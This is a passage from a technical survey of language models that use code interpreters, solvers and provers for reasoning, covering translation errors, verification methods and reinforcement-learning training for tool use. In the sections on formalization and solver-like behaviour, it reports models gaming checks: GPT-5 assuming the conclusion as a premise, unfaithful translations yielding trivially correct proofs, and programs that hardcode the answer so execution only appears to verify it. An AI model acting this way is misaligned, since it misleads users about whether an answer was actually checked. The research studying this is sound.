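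Every model in the table that reasons at length wrote less when it had Python, and Qwen3.6-Plus wrote less than a fifth as much. Total tokens went up for most of them, because the software sends the whole conversation back to the model in every round. GPT-5.5 read about 1,800 tokens per problem without tools and about 8,000 with them. Providers charge much less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes, so the cost still fell.

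Sonnet 4.6 ran without extended thinking, so Python had none to reduce, and its cost per problem more than doubled. But it solved nearly four times as many problems with Python, so its cost per correct answer fell from about 36 to 25 cents. GPT-5.5's fell from about 42 to 19 cents.

Tools save fewer tokens for smaller models. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3 reasoning models on symbolic calculations of increasing depth. Tools raised the total tokens of 4-billion-parameter models by up to about 35 percent when they needed several calls, while 30-billion-parameter models often used fewer tokens with tools. Execution was also necessary on this task. After the software disabled it at depth 32, with the earlier work still in view, accuracy was between 0 and 0.4 percent, about the level of chance, and further attempts did not help.

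Amonkar and colleagues report that on everyday scheduling, reasoning models usually wrote fewer reasoning tokens for a program than for a direct solution, except for Qwen3 on zebra puzzles. But the direct solutions were right more often.

### Results by type of problem

The figures are percentages of correct answers unless the table states otherwise, and the years are those of the studies.

| Type of problem | Better method | Text | Execution | Models | Study |
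|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | text, narrowly | 97.9 | 97.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kutakh, 2026 |
| Word problems with large numbers | execution | 69.1 | 78.0 | GPT-4o | He and Wang, 2025 |
| Inference that needs unstated knowledge | text | 81.8 | 27.4 | GPT-4o | He and Wang, 2025 |
| Deduction, 3 to 5 steps | neither | 90.0 | 90.7 | GPT-5 | Wang and colleagues, 2026 |
| Deduction, 14 to 17 steps | execution | 59.3 | 73.7 | GPT-5 | Wang and colleagues, 2026 |
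| Hard zebra puzzles, model without long reasoning | execution | 8.9 | 62.1 | GPT-4o | He and Wang, 2025 |
| Scheduling, trips and zebra puzzles, reasoning models | text | ahead in 12 of 16 comparisons | level or ahead in 4 | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini, GPT-5 | Amonkar and colleagues, 2025 |
| Hard combinatorial search | execution | 58.1 | 66.6 | Grok 4.20 | Pati and colleagues, 2026 |
| Competition mathematics (BeyondAIME) | execution, after training | 71.0 | 82.5 | TRICE-30B | Cheng and colleagues, 2026 |

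## How do translations go wrong, and when does nobody notice?

Since a solver's answer is always right for the formal problem it receives, any mistake comes from the translation. Some mistakes trigger SATLM's ERROR, UNSAT or AMBIG signal. Others trigger no signal, such as the swapped prices that led to the answer that Mia buys seven notebooks.

Stricter formal tools don't catch these silent errors either. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a programmer writes a contract that states what the code must guarantee, and the verifier proves that the code meets it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract for sorting a list that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this contract. The paper's test set contains 182 Dafny examples in which the contract and the English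 description disagree, and all of them pass verification, because the verifier checks the code only against the contract.

### Kinds of translation error

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, sorted the errors that models make when they turn a logic problem into formal premises and a conclusion. These are the main ones:

| Group | Error | Original | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
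| Mistranslation | wrong connective | if P, then Q | P and Q |
| Mistranslation | reversed direction | if P, then Q | if Q, then P |
| Mistranslation | swapped arguments | R(a, b) | R(b, a) |
| Mistranslation | wrong quantifier | every x | some x |
| Mistranslation | wrong predicate | likes | loves |
| Omission | dropped condition | every P is Q | everything is Q |
| Fabrication | added premise | (nothing) | P |
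| Fabrication | conclusion as premise | prove P | assume P |
| Contradiction | premises that clash | P | P, and also not P |

A solver can detect contradictory premises, but the other errors usually produce syntactically valid formulas that don't contradict each other. In one of Amster and colleagues' Dafny examples, a method should remove the first element of a list, but its contract says to remove the last. Someone planted that error as a test, but models also reverse meanings unprompted, as in the repaired formula for "No young person teaches", which meant that all young people teach.

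Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into the language of the proof checker Lean and prove the answers. One problem's conclusion was about a design by Max, meaning one he created. DeepSeek-R1 translated this as a design that Max adores, remarked on this reading in its reasoning, and gave the wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.5, which judged the translations, missed the change.

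A wrong translation can also lead to the right answer. One problem includes the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and asks whether it won the most medals at the last Summer Olympics. The proof needs an extra rule connecting a win at a place to a win at the event held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion, so the proof was trivial and the answer, "true", was correct. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, could not prove the conclusion, added the conclusion as a premise, and reported "uncertain". Scoring only the answers would therefore favor the unfaithful translation.

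When one model wrote the translation and the proof together, the judge attributed only 29 of 124 wrong answers to unfaithful translations. This count excludes errors the judge missed and unfaithful translations that still led to right answers, as in the Olympic case. Kim and colleagues also tried a two-stage version that locked the translation before the model wrote the proof. GPT-5 added its own premises to the locked translation in 107 of 909 runs, usually the conclusion itself. A simple comparison of the two stages exposes these additions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation, but it made its errors in the first stage, where there was nothing to compare them with.

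### LINC

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) analyzes translation errors closely and introduces a system that resembles Logic-LM. A language model translates a problem's premises and conclusion into first-order logic ten times. For each version, Prover9 decides whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The system discards versions with syntax errors and takes the most common verdict among the rest.

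The LINC paper compares LINC with three methods that don't use a prover, including chain-of-thought, and gives those methods ten votes as well. On 182 FOLIO problems, the 15.5-billion-parameter model StarCoder+ scored 56.0 percent with LINC and 41.8 with the best other method, while GPT-3.5 scored 62.6 and 54.9. GPT-4 scored 72.5 with LINC and 75.3 with chain-of-thought, but that difference is not statistically significant. LINC's lead was much larger on 360 ProofWriter problems, whose short artificial sentences are easy to translate. With LINC, GPT-4 reached 98.3 percent, 26 points above chain-of-thought, and GPT-3.5 reached 96.4. Having the model write the formulas and then judge the conclusion itself was no better than having it answer at once.

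Olausson and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. One is lost common knowledge. In one problem, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. GPT-4's formulas included these two facts:

```
all x. all y. (Person(x) & Reads(x,y) & Book(y) -> Gains(x,Knowledge))
Reads(Harry, Walden)
```

No formula states that Harry is a person, so Prover9 could not conclude that he gained knowledge and returned "uncertain".

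Another failure comes from inconsistent predicates. GPT-4 turned the statement that Heinrich Schmidt was a Nazi German politician into the single predicate `NaziGermanPolitician`. The conclusion, that he was German, used a separate predicate, `German`, so Prover9 again returned "uncertain".

The remaining failure is invalid syntax, which affected 13 percent of GPT-4's translations and 38 percent of StarCoder+'s. Models often used the same name in two incompatible ways, such as `Summer(July4)` in one formula and `Loves(Alex, Summer)` in another. Voting across the ten versions makes up for most invalid ones, but it can't correct a fault that most of them share. Only 2 percent of GPT-4's final results on FOLIO were errors.

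When a translation loses information, the verdict is more likely to be "uncertain". With GPT-4 on the FOLIO problems, LINC answered "uncertain" 57 percent of the time and chain-of-thought 41 percent. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for chain-of-thought. But it correctly identified only 60 percent of the true and false conclusions, while chain-of-thought identified 75 percent. LINC's definite answers are therefore more trustworthy than chain-of-thought's, but its "uncertain" can mean either that the premises leave the question open or that the translation lost something.

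Chain-of-thought made different mistakes. Sometimes it reasoned toward "no evidence" and then answered "false". In another example, GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa because students with an F1 visa need to apply for a work permit and Mike needs to apply for one. This confuses "if P, then Q" with "if Q, then P", a mistake that a prover never makes.

Of the 182 problems, only LINC failed on 29, only chain-of-thought failed on 24, and both failed on 21, of which 16 had ambiguous or faulty questions. Always choosing the right method for each problem would have solved 161, or 88 percent. This is an upper limit because no perfect way to choose exists, but it shows that the two methods complement each other. The three methods without a prover failed in ways much more similar to one another.

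### Solving the problem before translating it

A solver guarantees only the answers it finds itself. Reasoning models write a long chain-of-thought, or trace, before the program, and they can solve the problem in that trace. Amonkar and colleagues call this solver-like behavior and define it as text that assigns, tests or rules out values for the problem's unknowns. In the seating puzzle, choosing a variable to represent each person's seat is part of translating, but working out that Cy must be in seat 3 because Dee is in seat 4 is solver-like.

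The study collected 2,000 traces with their programs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.8-27B. The problems came from four sets of 100: calendar scheduling, planning a day of meetings around a city, zebra puzzles and stacking blocks. Each set had two formal languages, Python and Z3, except that stacking blocks used PDDL instead of Z3. DeepSeek used only one language per set because the model behind its API changed during the study. Gemma 4 31B labeled every paragraph in the traces, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 103 of 110 sampled paragraphs.

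Solver-like behavior appeared in 85 percent of the traces and took up 24 percent of all reasoning tokens. In 77 percent of the traces, the solver-like paragraphs alone contained a complete answer. The behavior also grew with problem size on some tasks, and large problems are where a solver should save the most work. On meeting planning, it averaged 3,873 tokens per trace for the smallest third of the problems and 10,971 for the largest third.

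Most of this work was redundant, because the program usually found the answer again from scratch. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9 percent) reused something from the trace's answer. The table shows what each type would look like for the seating puzzle. The last column covers programs whose trace had reached a complete but wrong answer.

| Type of program | In the seating puzzle | Programs | Correct despite a wrong trace answer |
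|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | prints "Bob is in seat 2" | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | starts with Cy in seat 3 and finds the rest | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | searches, but breaks ties in favor of the trace's answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | searches under all the clues | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

Running a hardcoded program verifies only that it prints what the model wrote, so it doesn't provide the benefit commonly claimed for writing reasoning as a program, that anyone can run it and verify the result. Scoring the output doesn't reveal the hardcoding either. All 26 hardcoded programs whose trace had reached the right answer counted as correct, although no search had taken place. Such a program is no more verifiable than a chain-of-thought, but a reader who doesn't open it may trust it more.

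Hardcoding was mostly limited to one case, since 40 of the 47 hardcoded programs came from gpt-oss-120b writing Python for meeting planning. But even independent programs can repeat the trace's mistakes. When the trace's answer was wrong, 37 of the 84 independent programs printed the same wrong answer, most likely because one misreading of the problem shaped both the trace and the program. Agreement between a model's reasoning and its program is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than agreement between two separate attempts.

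Amonkar and colleagues compared different attempts at the same problem and found that the amount of solver-like behavior had no detectable effect on accuracy. They also tried three ways of reducing it. Two were versions of a warning in the prompt, and each cut the behavior's share of the trace by about a quarter without changing accuracy. The number of meeting plans that gpt-oss-120b hardcoded fell from 40 to 0 with one version and to 1 with the other, though some of its programs still followed an order of visits that the model had chosen in the trace. The third way, putting five problems in one prompt, shortened all the reasoning and lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

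Hiding the values worked far better. The prompt replaced every name, time and duration with a placeholder, so the task became scheduling a meeting of length D1 for Person1 and Person2 between T3 and T5. The placeholders were numbered randomly, so their numbers didn't reveal the order of the times. The model wrote a program using these placeholders, and the software supplied the real values only when the program ran, so the model couldn't hardcode an answer from them. Solver-like tokens fell by 97 percent, from 2,820 to 78 per problem, with no loss of accuracy.

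Amonkar and colleagues tested placeholders on calendar scheduling and meeting planning, with gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.8-27B. The method works only when a problem's values can be separated cleanly from its structure. It also made Qwen's reasoning 54 percent longer, partly because the model reasoned about possible unusual values it could not see. A model that misreads the structure, for example by reversing "before" and "after", will still write a wrong program.

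The study doesn't include Claude, GPT or Gemini models because measuring solver-like behavior requires the whole reasoning trace, and their developers release at most a summary. How often these models solve a problem before translating it is therefore unknown.

### Translating back into English

In practice, nobody has a correct translation to compare a new one with. One way to check a translation without one is to translate the formal version back into English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adds a third step, in which a model translates the English back into formulas. An SMT solver then searches for a situation in which the original formulas and the new ones disagree. If there is none, the two versions are logically equivalent.

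The test covered 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law and used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first, the two formulas agreed for 45 to 67 percent of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When they disagreed, a model identified the step that had gone wrong and redid it. With Claude in every role, this raised agreement to about 85 percent in both areas. GPT-5.2 identified the first step as the faulty one almost every time, and its results improved when Claude did the diagnosis instead.

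Agreement is only indirect evidence of a faithful translation. One researcher compared 25 of Claude's formulas with the original rules, without knowing which had passed the check, and found 21 faithful and four with minor flaws. The check had rejected three of the four flawed formulas, but also eight of the faithful ones. The sample is far too small to give reliable rates.

The method can't detect an error that appears in both formulas. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version and the second formula will lack it too. Exceptions cause the opposite problem, a mismatch introduced after the first translation. The English version tended to restate a rule that suspends an obligation as a positive rule, and the second formula then inverted the meaning. A language model that compared the English texts judged about 16 percent of the rules whose formulas agreed to be unrelated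 to the original or to contradict it, though that model also makes mistakes with legal text.

Amster and colleagues compare the English texts directly. In their tool, claimcheck, one model describes the formal version without seeing the original requirement, and a second model judges whether the description and the requirement mean the same thing. The requirement is hidden from the first model because reading "sort a list" would bias it toward describing the formal version as sorting. Showing it the requirement lowered the detection rate for faulty translations by 6 to 9 percentage points.

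On the Dafny contracts, claimcheck caught 94.5 percent of the mismatches and accepted 91.7 percent of the correct contracts. A single model that was given both the original text and its formal translation, with the same list of harmless rewordings and typical faults, caught 92.3 percent and accepted 85.6 percent. Here the main gain from claimcheck was fewer false alarms. On formal statements of theorems in Lean, claimcheck accepted more of the correct ones than the single model but caught fewer of the wrong ones, 88.4 against 95.9 percent.

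Two results limit the case for back-translation. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a single call with the list did about as well as a two-step version, so the extra step may mainly help weaker judges. Most of the faults were mechanical edits, such as negating a whole statement, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with model-written statements, in which back-translation scored 0.65 and direct comparison scored 0.85 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

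### Trained judges and missing context

A developer can also train a model to score how well a formal version matches its source. FormalAlign (2025) is one such model for mathematical statements, and Amster and colleagues report that GPT-4, used as a judge without such training, had much lower precision. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that such a scorer gives a learned estimate for the whole translation, whereas a solver can decide whether two formulas are equivalent.

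Any judge of a translation, human or model, also needs enough context. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes a statement about a vector space V taken from a longer text. The statement is meant to hold over both the real and the complex numbers, but its wording doesn't define V. Gaps like this led both models and human annotators to wrong verdicts. This matters because translation errors are common in advanced material. In a pilot study reported in *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), 19 percent of a model's formal versions of graduate-level analysis did not preserve the original meaning.

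### Comparing independent translations

If a sentence is unclear, a model that translates it several times will probably not choose the same reading every time. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, used this to find unclear safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each of 64 requirements five times, and Z3 compared the results in pairs. Suppose a requirement gives a temperature range of 33 to 40 °C. One translation might include both limits and another exclude them:

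33 ≤ t ≤ 40  and  33 < t < 40

Z3 finds that t = 33 satisfies the first formula but not the second. The system passes this value to the model, which rewrites the requirement to state the limits explicitly, and the user reviews the new wording.

The check flagged 12 of the 64 requirements, and after rewriting, all five translations of each agreed. But agreement doesn't prove that the new text states what the engineers meant, so the user's review still matters. The method also misses a requirement that the model misreads the same way every time. LINC's ten votes can miss the same errors, and because LINC compares only verdicts, it can also miss differences between formulas that lead to the same verdict.

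Hall and Eiers also deliberately changed requirements, for instance by altering a value or removing a condition, and their system detected 249 of 256 changes (97.3 percent). This rate measures how well the system detects differences from its existing formulas. It doesn't measure how many of its own translation errors the system would catch, because those errors would be in the formulas themselves.

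Some faults can be found without a second translation. Z3 found that the condition triggering one venous pressure requirement could never occur, because another requirement kept the pressure well above the relevant limit. An engineer would have to judge whether that was intentional.

### Checking against a grammar

The checks so far mostly rely on language models to interpret the English, so the same misunderstanding can affect both the translation and the check. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use a hand-written grammar of English instead. The grammar analyzes the sentence, and fixed rules convert each possible reading into first-order logic. "Every student read a book", for example, has two:

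∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x)))

∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y, x)))

"Every student read a book" can mean that each student may have read a different book or that they all read the same one. FOL-Proof accepts the model's formula if Z3 finds it equivalent to at least one reading of the sentence. It rejects the formula only if an exhaustive search of the readings finds no match, and otherwise gives no verdict.

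Comparing every translation to a single reference is a problem when a sentence has more than one legitimate reading, and accepting several readings avoids it. Clark and Katz cite human reviews in which up to 48 percent of the sentences in a collection had more than one legitimate reading. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), on translating descriptions of program behavior, likewise aims for a faithful translation rather than the only authoritative one.

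FOL-Proof's verdicts were almost always correct on ProofWriter, PrOntoQA, RuleTaker and a new set of deliberately difficult sentences. When Clark and Katz passed only approved formulas to the solver, every answer the system gave was correct. These results leave out the cases without a verdict, so they don't show how much text the method can handle. Three of the four test sets consist of simple artificial sentences, and the target logic has no functions or equality. A model repaired 4.8 percent of rejected formulas without feedback, 22.8 percent with feedback, and 62.6 percent when it saw the closest valid reading.

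The check also works one sentence at a time. It could accept the formula for Harry reading *Walden*, because that formula matches its sentence. But it would miss the omitted fact that Harry is a person, because no sentence in the problem states it.

### Checking text against formal rules

Once rules have been formalized, a solver can check other text against them, such as a chatbot's replies. Hall and Eiers had Claude answer 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in given situations, then used Z3 to test whether each answer followed from the formal requirements. At first, 55.4 percent did. The figure rose to 80.0 percent when the model was told which requirements its answer violated, and to 98.5 percent when it was also given a counterexample, a specific machine state in which the requirements held but its answer did not.

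The same formal rules provided the feedback and the final score, so the 98.5 percent measures agreement with the translated requirements. An answer that matches a mistranslated rule would also pass.

*Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) trains a model on questions and answers drawn from company policy documents, paired with their translations into the input language of SMT solvers, so that a solver can check whether a chatbot's reply complies with the policy. The evaluation measures how closely each formula matches a reference, which shows how well the model translates but not how many non-compliant replies the system would catch in use.

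In a system like this, the translation must be as faithful to the reply as to the policy, even when the reply is wrong. *FaithformBench* (2026) states this requirement for steps in mathematical reasoning. A faithful formal version of a wrong step must keep the error so that the checker can reject it. Suppose a policy allows refunds within 30 days and a chatbot promises one after 40. If the translating model, influenced by the policy, writes 30 instead of 40, the solver will approve the formula, and the customer will still receive the wrong promise.

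## How do models learn when to call an interpreter?

A PAL program runs once, after the model has finished writing, so the model can't react to the result. In tool-integrated reasoning, the model writes text and code, reads what the code returned, and continues. It can correct a faulty program or change its plan, but it also has to decide when code is worth writing.

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, describe the process as a loop. In round k, the language model M writes text r and code c, and the interpreter I returns the output o:

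(r_k, c_k) = M(Q, s_{k-1})

o_k = I(c_k)

Q is the question and s_{k-1} is everything from the earlier rounds, including the outputs. When the model writes the marker that closes a block of code, the software pauses the model, runs the code in a sandbox and inserts the output into the text. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer.

### Two traces

Feng, Huang and colleagues (*ReTool*, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to work this way. In one test question, the model must find the largest four-digit number N that becomes a multiple of 7 whichever one of its digits is changed to 1, then add the quotient and remainder when N is divided by 1,000.

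The trained model first wrote a program to find the remainders of 1000, 100, 10 and 1 on division by 7, and the interpreter returned 6, 2, 3 and 1. The model then wrote that it needed four digits satisfying the conditions and that code could try them all. Its second program did much the same as this one:

```
for n in range(9999, 999, -1):
    d = str(n)
    changed = [int(d[:i] + "1" + d[i+1:]) for i in range(4)]
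    if all(c % 7 == 0 for c in changed):
        print(n, n // 1000 + n % 1000)
        break
```

The interpreter returned N = 5694 and the sum 5 + 694 = 699, which the model gave as its answer.

Before reinforcement learning, the model worked in text and answered 629, from N = 5624. Feng and colleagues present this as an example of text leading to numerical errors, but 5624 has the required property, since 1624, 5124, 5614 and 5621 are all multiples of 7. The model overlooked that the tens digit could also be 9, which leaves the same remainder as 2 when divided by 7. A loop that checks numbers from the largest down would find the larger number first. The text version had the remainders right, so the first program was probably unnecessary.

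Reading the output matters most when a program fails. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model rearranging stacks of blocks. Its first program tried sequences of moves one after another, and the sandbox stopped it after 60 seconds. Its second program searched more efficiently and found a solution, and its third replayed the moves and confirmed that they worked.

### Learning from worked traces

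Early systems such as ToRA (2023) learned tool use by imitation. Researchers usually collected tool-use traces from a stronger model and trained a smaller one to reproduce them. For ReTool, Feng and colleagues took text solutions, had a model replace calculations with code and its output, and discarded traces with wrong final answers.

The training objective leaves out the interpreter's output, as Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) set out in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*:

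L = -(1 / Σ δ_j) · Σ δ_j · log P(x_j | all earlier tokens)

x_j is the j-th token of the trace, and δ_j is 1 for tokens the model should generate and 0 for tokens that came from the interpreter. Training lowers L, which makes the text and code in the worked traces more probable. If Olivia's bagel program prints 8, the model can use the 8 as context when it generates the next sentence, but it isn't trained to predict that number.

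According to *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), models trained by imitation learn the habits in their training traces and often fail to adapt their tool use to the difficulty of the problem.

### Reinforcement learning with an interpreter

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several complete responses to each problem, and an interpreter runs any code as the model writes it. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the choices in successful responses more likely, including when to call the interpreter. ReTool and ToRL both give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and -1 for a wrong one.

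ToRL uses an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward - group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of four responses is right, the rewards are 1, -1, -1 and -1. The right response gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get -0.58 each. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

This calculation also excludes the interpreter's output, because reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of the model's choices and the model did not choose the output. Li and colleagues add that including it might lead the model to memorize particular outputs instead of learning general patterns of reasoning.

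In both experiments, the models used more code as training progressed. In ToRL, the share of responses with code rose from 40 to 80 percent within the first 100 training steps. In ReTool, the share ended near 98 percent, and the programs grew to almost five times their original length. The average response still shrank from about 10,000 to 6,000 tokens, because short programs replaced long calculations. Neither reward depended on whether the model used code, although ToRL's prompt asked for programs.

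Li and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when a program failed to run. This did not improve accuracy, perhaps because it encouraged the model to write overly simple code. Allowing two calls per response instead of one raised average accuracy by about 2 points but lengthened each training step from 237 to 288 seconds.

The table shows how much each stage of training contributed. ReTool's figures are for the AIME 2024 contest, and R1-Code-Interpreter's are averages over 37 reasoning and planning tasks that the 14-billion-parameter model was not trained on.

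| Training | ReTool | R1-Code-Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 44.1 |
| None, with an interpreter | not reported | 44.4 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, text only | 40.0 | not reported |
| Imitation, with an interpreter | 40.9 | 60.1 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, with an interpreter | 67.0 | 72.4 |

Giving the untrained 14-billion-parameter model an interpreter added only 0.3 points, so most of its later gain came from learning to use one. ReTool's comparison with text is cleaner because both versions started from the same model and went through both kinds of training. The version with an interpreter scored 27 points higher after 400 steps of reinforcement learning than the text version after 1,080. ToRL's 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3 percent on the same contest, about 14 points (roughly four problems out of 30) above the same model trained in text.

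These text baselines are weak by current standards. Recent reasoning models have less to gain from an interpreter on AIME, though the TRICE models still did better with one.

### Training on many kinds of task

When Chen and colleagues extended reinforcement learning from one training task to 107, the best average improvement fell from 27.4 points to 3.3 points.

They explain this by the comparison within each group. If the model solves a problem with probability p, and rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average squared distance of a reward from the mean of a group of G responses is

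p(1 - p)(1 - 1/G)

In reinforcement learning, a model learns most from problems it solves about half the time and little from those it always or never solves. A mixed training set contains many problems at those extremes. Chen and colleagues therefore sampled 20 answers to each problem and gave it a score of 4p(1 - p), where p is the share of right answers. A problem with 10 right answers scores 1, and one with 19 scores 0.19. They began training with the highest-scoring quarter of the problems and added the others in stages. This raised the average gain from reinforcement learning from 3.4 to 9.3 points.

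Skipping the imitation stage led to almost no improvement, but ToRL succeeded without one. This may be because ToRL started with models specialized in mathematics and trained them only on mathematics.

Other groups have changed the training traces or which responses they keep. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues changed ReTool's training traces to include habits such as checking intermediate results and working backward from the goal. This helped two of three models, but Qwen3-8B did worse than with the standard traces. SimpleTIR, which *UnifiedPlayers* (2026) places in the same line of work, discards responses containing a round with neither code nor a final answer.

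### Solutions within a fixed length

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue mathematically that tools extend what a model can do. They start from an earlier theory that when a model reasons only in text, reinforcement learning just changes the probability of responses the model could already produce before training.

Their first theorem uses a random function H, whose values nobody can predict without looking them up. If a problem asks for an m-bit value of H, a model without a tool has to guess and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. For 20 bits, that is about one chance in a million. A model with access to H can look up the value, so the tool makes some correct responses easy that are practically out of reach in text. The proof concerns a specially constructed problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary mathematics.

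The second theorem applies when a response may use at most B tokens, including the question and any tool output. Checking every number from 1 to n in text takes more tokens as n grows, while a Python loop takes a few dozen for any n. So for any limit B, there is a problem size beyond which the model can carry out the method with Python but not in text.

The theorem compares ways of carrying out the same method, but a different method may fit within the limit. For example, a model can't write out ten million additions to sum the numbers from 1 to 10,000,000, but it can use the formula n(n + 1)/2. The argument also assumes that the model writes a correct program and that the data fit in the prompt. A system of 1,000 equations has a million coefficients, which wouldn't fit.

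Lin and Xu tested the idea by training Qwen3-8B to use Python on 10,000 problems and measuring pass@k, the probability, in percent, that at least one of k attempts is right. Omni-MATH-512 is a set of 512 very hard competition problems.

| Test | Attempts | Text | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 63.3 | 78.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 51.8 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
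| Omni-MATH-512 | 1 | 35.9 | 51.3 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 256 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

A gap between the model with Python and the text model remained after 256 attempts, which suggests that Python did more than make the model more consistent. The model with Python solved 15.4 percent of all Omni-MATH-512 problems that the text model never solved, but failed on another 1.8 percent that the text model did solve. In theory, the model could have avoided these losses by ignoring the tool.

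The text model appears to be the original Qwen3-8B, without the additional reinforcement learning, so part of the gap may come from training. This matters most when each model gets only one attempt. With many attempts, the original model may be a fair baseline, because earlier research found that original models can overtake versions trained further in text.

Lin and Xu also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each problem suits a standard algorithm. Python helped most on the problems with the highest ratings, but even on those with the lowest it added about 9 points after 256 attempts. In one geometry problem, the model first derived an equation in text and then wrote a program to test it for all 10,000 pairs of whole numbers up to 100.

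### More calls without more accuracy

The trained model usually reasoned in text for a long time before it wrote any code. To make it start earlier, Lin and Xu added a small reward bonus for early code, but this made training collapse. Suppose all four responses in a group are correct and their bonuses are 0.1, 0, 0 and -0.1. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and -1.41. A correct response is thus penalized heavily just for using code late.

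Lin and Xu then calculated the advantage from correctness alone and added a limited bonus afterwards, so that a correct response always kept a positive advantage. On AIME 2025, the model wrote its first program about 1,000 tokens into the response instead of about 4,000, and the average number of code rounds rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy did not change measurably, so how often a model uses code is a poor measure of how much the code helps.

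### Choosing between text and code

Calling an interpreter is worthwhile if it raises the probability of a correct answer enough to justify the extra time and compute. This depends on the model as well as the question, because a stronger model can solve more problems in text alone.

*Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) studied how models choose between text and code in OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which lets a model run Python while it answers. GPT-4o correctly multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones with code. It made mistakes on numbers in between, where it still used text although the numbers were already too long. The weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini switched to code at smaller numbers and made no mistakes.

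Telling a model to use code isn't enough, because the code may not do anything useful. In Game 24, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-3.5 wrote a program that tried different orders and operations, while GPT-4o mini guessed an expression in text and used Python only to evaluate it. GPT-4o answered 5 percent of the puzzles correctly when asked for only code, 23 percent when asked for only text, and 88 percent with a longer system prompt from the agent framework AutoGen. On questions about dates, GPT-4o scored 88 percent in text and 64 percent in code.

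Across 14 tasks and six models, none of the seven existing methods was always best. The most successful new method had the model answer once in text and once in code, then combine the two answers. Its scores, normalized by the best score on each task, averaged 79.5, compared with 73.9 for text alone and 77.2 for code alone. However, it used more tokens and time.

In *CodeSteer*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to guide a larger model's choice between text and code. The guide, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, reads each of the larger model's answers and either accepts it or suggests another approach, such as switching from text to code. A script checks whether the code contains a real search or merely restates a guess, and the guide receives the result. The larger model also writes code to check its own answer.

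The guide learned first from 12,000 successful sequences of advice and then from 5,500 pairs of better and worse advice. To rank the advice in each pair, Chen and colleagues scored a correct final answer in round i as 15 - i and a wrong one as -i, which favored advice that led quickly to correct answers. Because a wrong answer in round 2 scored higher than one in round 5, the guide could have learned to stop early, so they used only pairs in which at least one score was positive.

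The tests used SymBench, a set of 37 tasks of adjustable difficulty. The first row below gives averages on the same relative scale, and the other rows give percentages solved.

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with CodeSteer | OpenAI o1, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 37 tasks | 53.3 | 86.4 | 82.7 |
| Sudoku | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Multiplication | 11 | 95 | 43 |
| Rearranging blocks | 43 | 52 | 100 |
| Logical equations | 52 | 78 | 100 |

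The average combines tasks on which each model had a large lead. The reasoning model o1 solved every block and equation problem in text, while the guided GPT-4o did much better at Sudoku and multiplication. The guide had trained on 28 of the 37 tasks. On the other nine, it raised GPT-4o's average from 34.5 to 81.3, slightly above o1's 79.4, so some of what it learned carried over to new tasks.

### Needless and missing calls

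Newer models still make both kinds of mistake. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that every model tested made some tool calls on simple questions, with an average of 0.93. Models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards used tools 65 percent more often than other open models, so such training may encourage unnecessary calls. Calls can also lower a model's score by filling the context with irrelevant text, and the paper attributes an 11.49 percent drop in Gemini 3's score to this.

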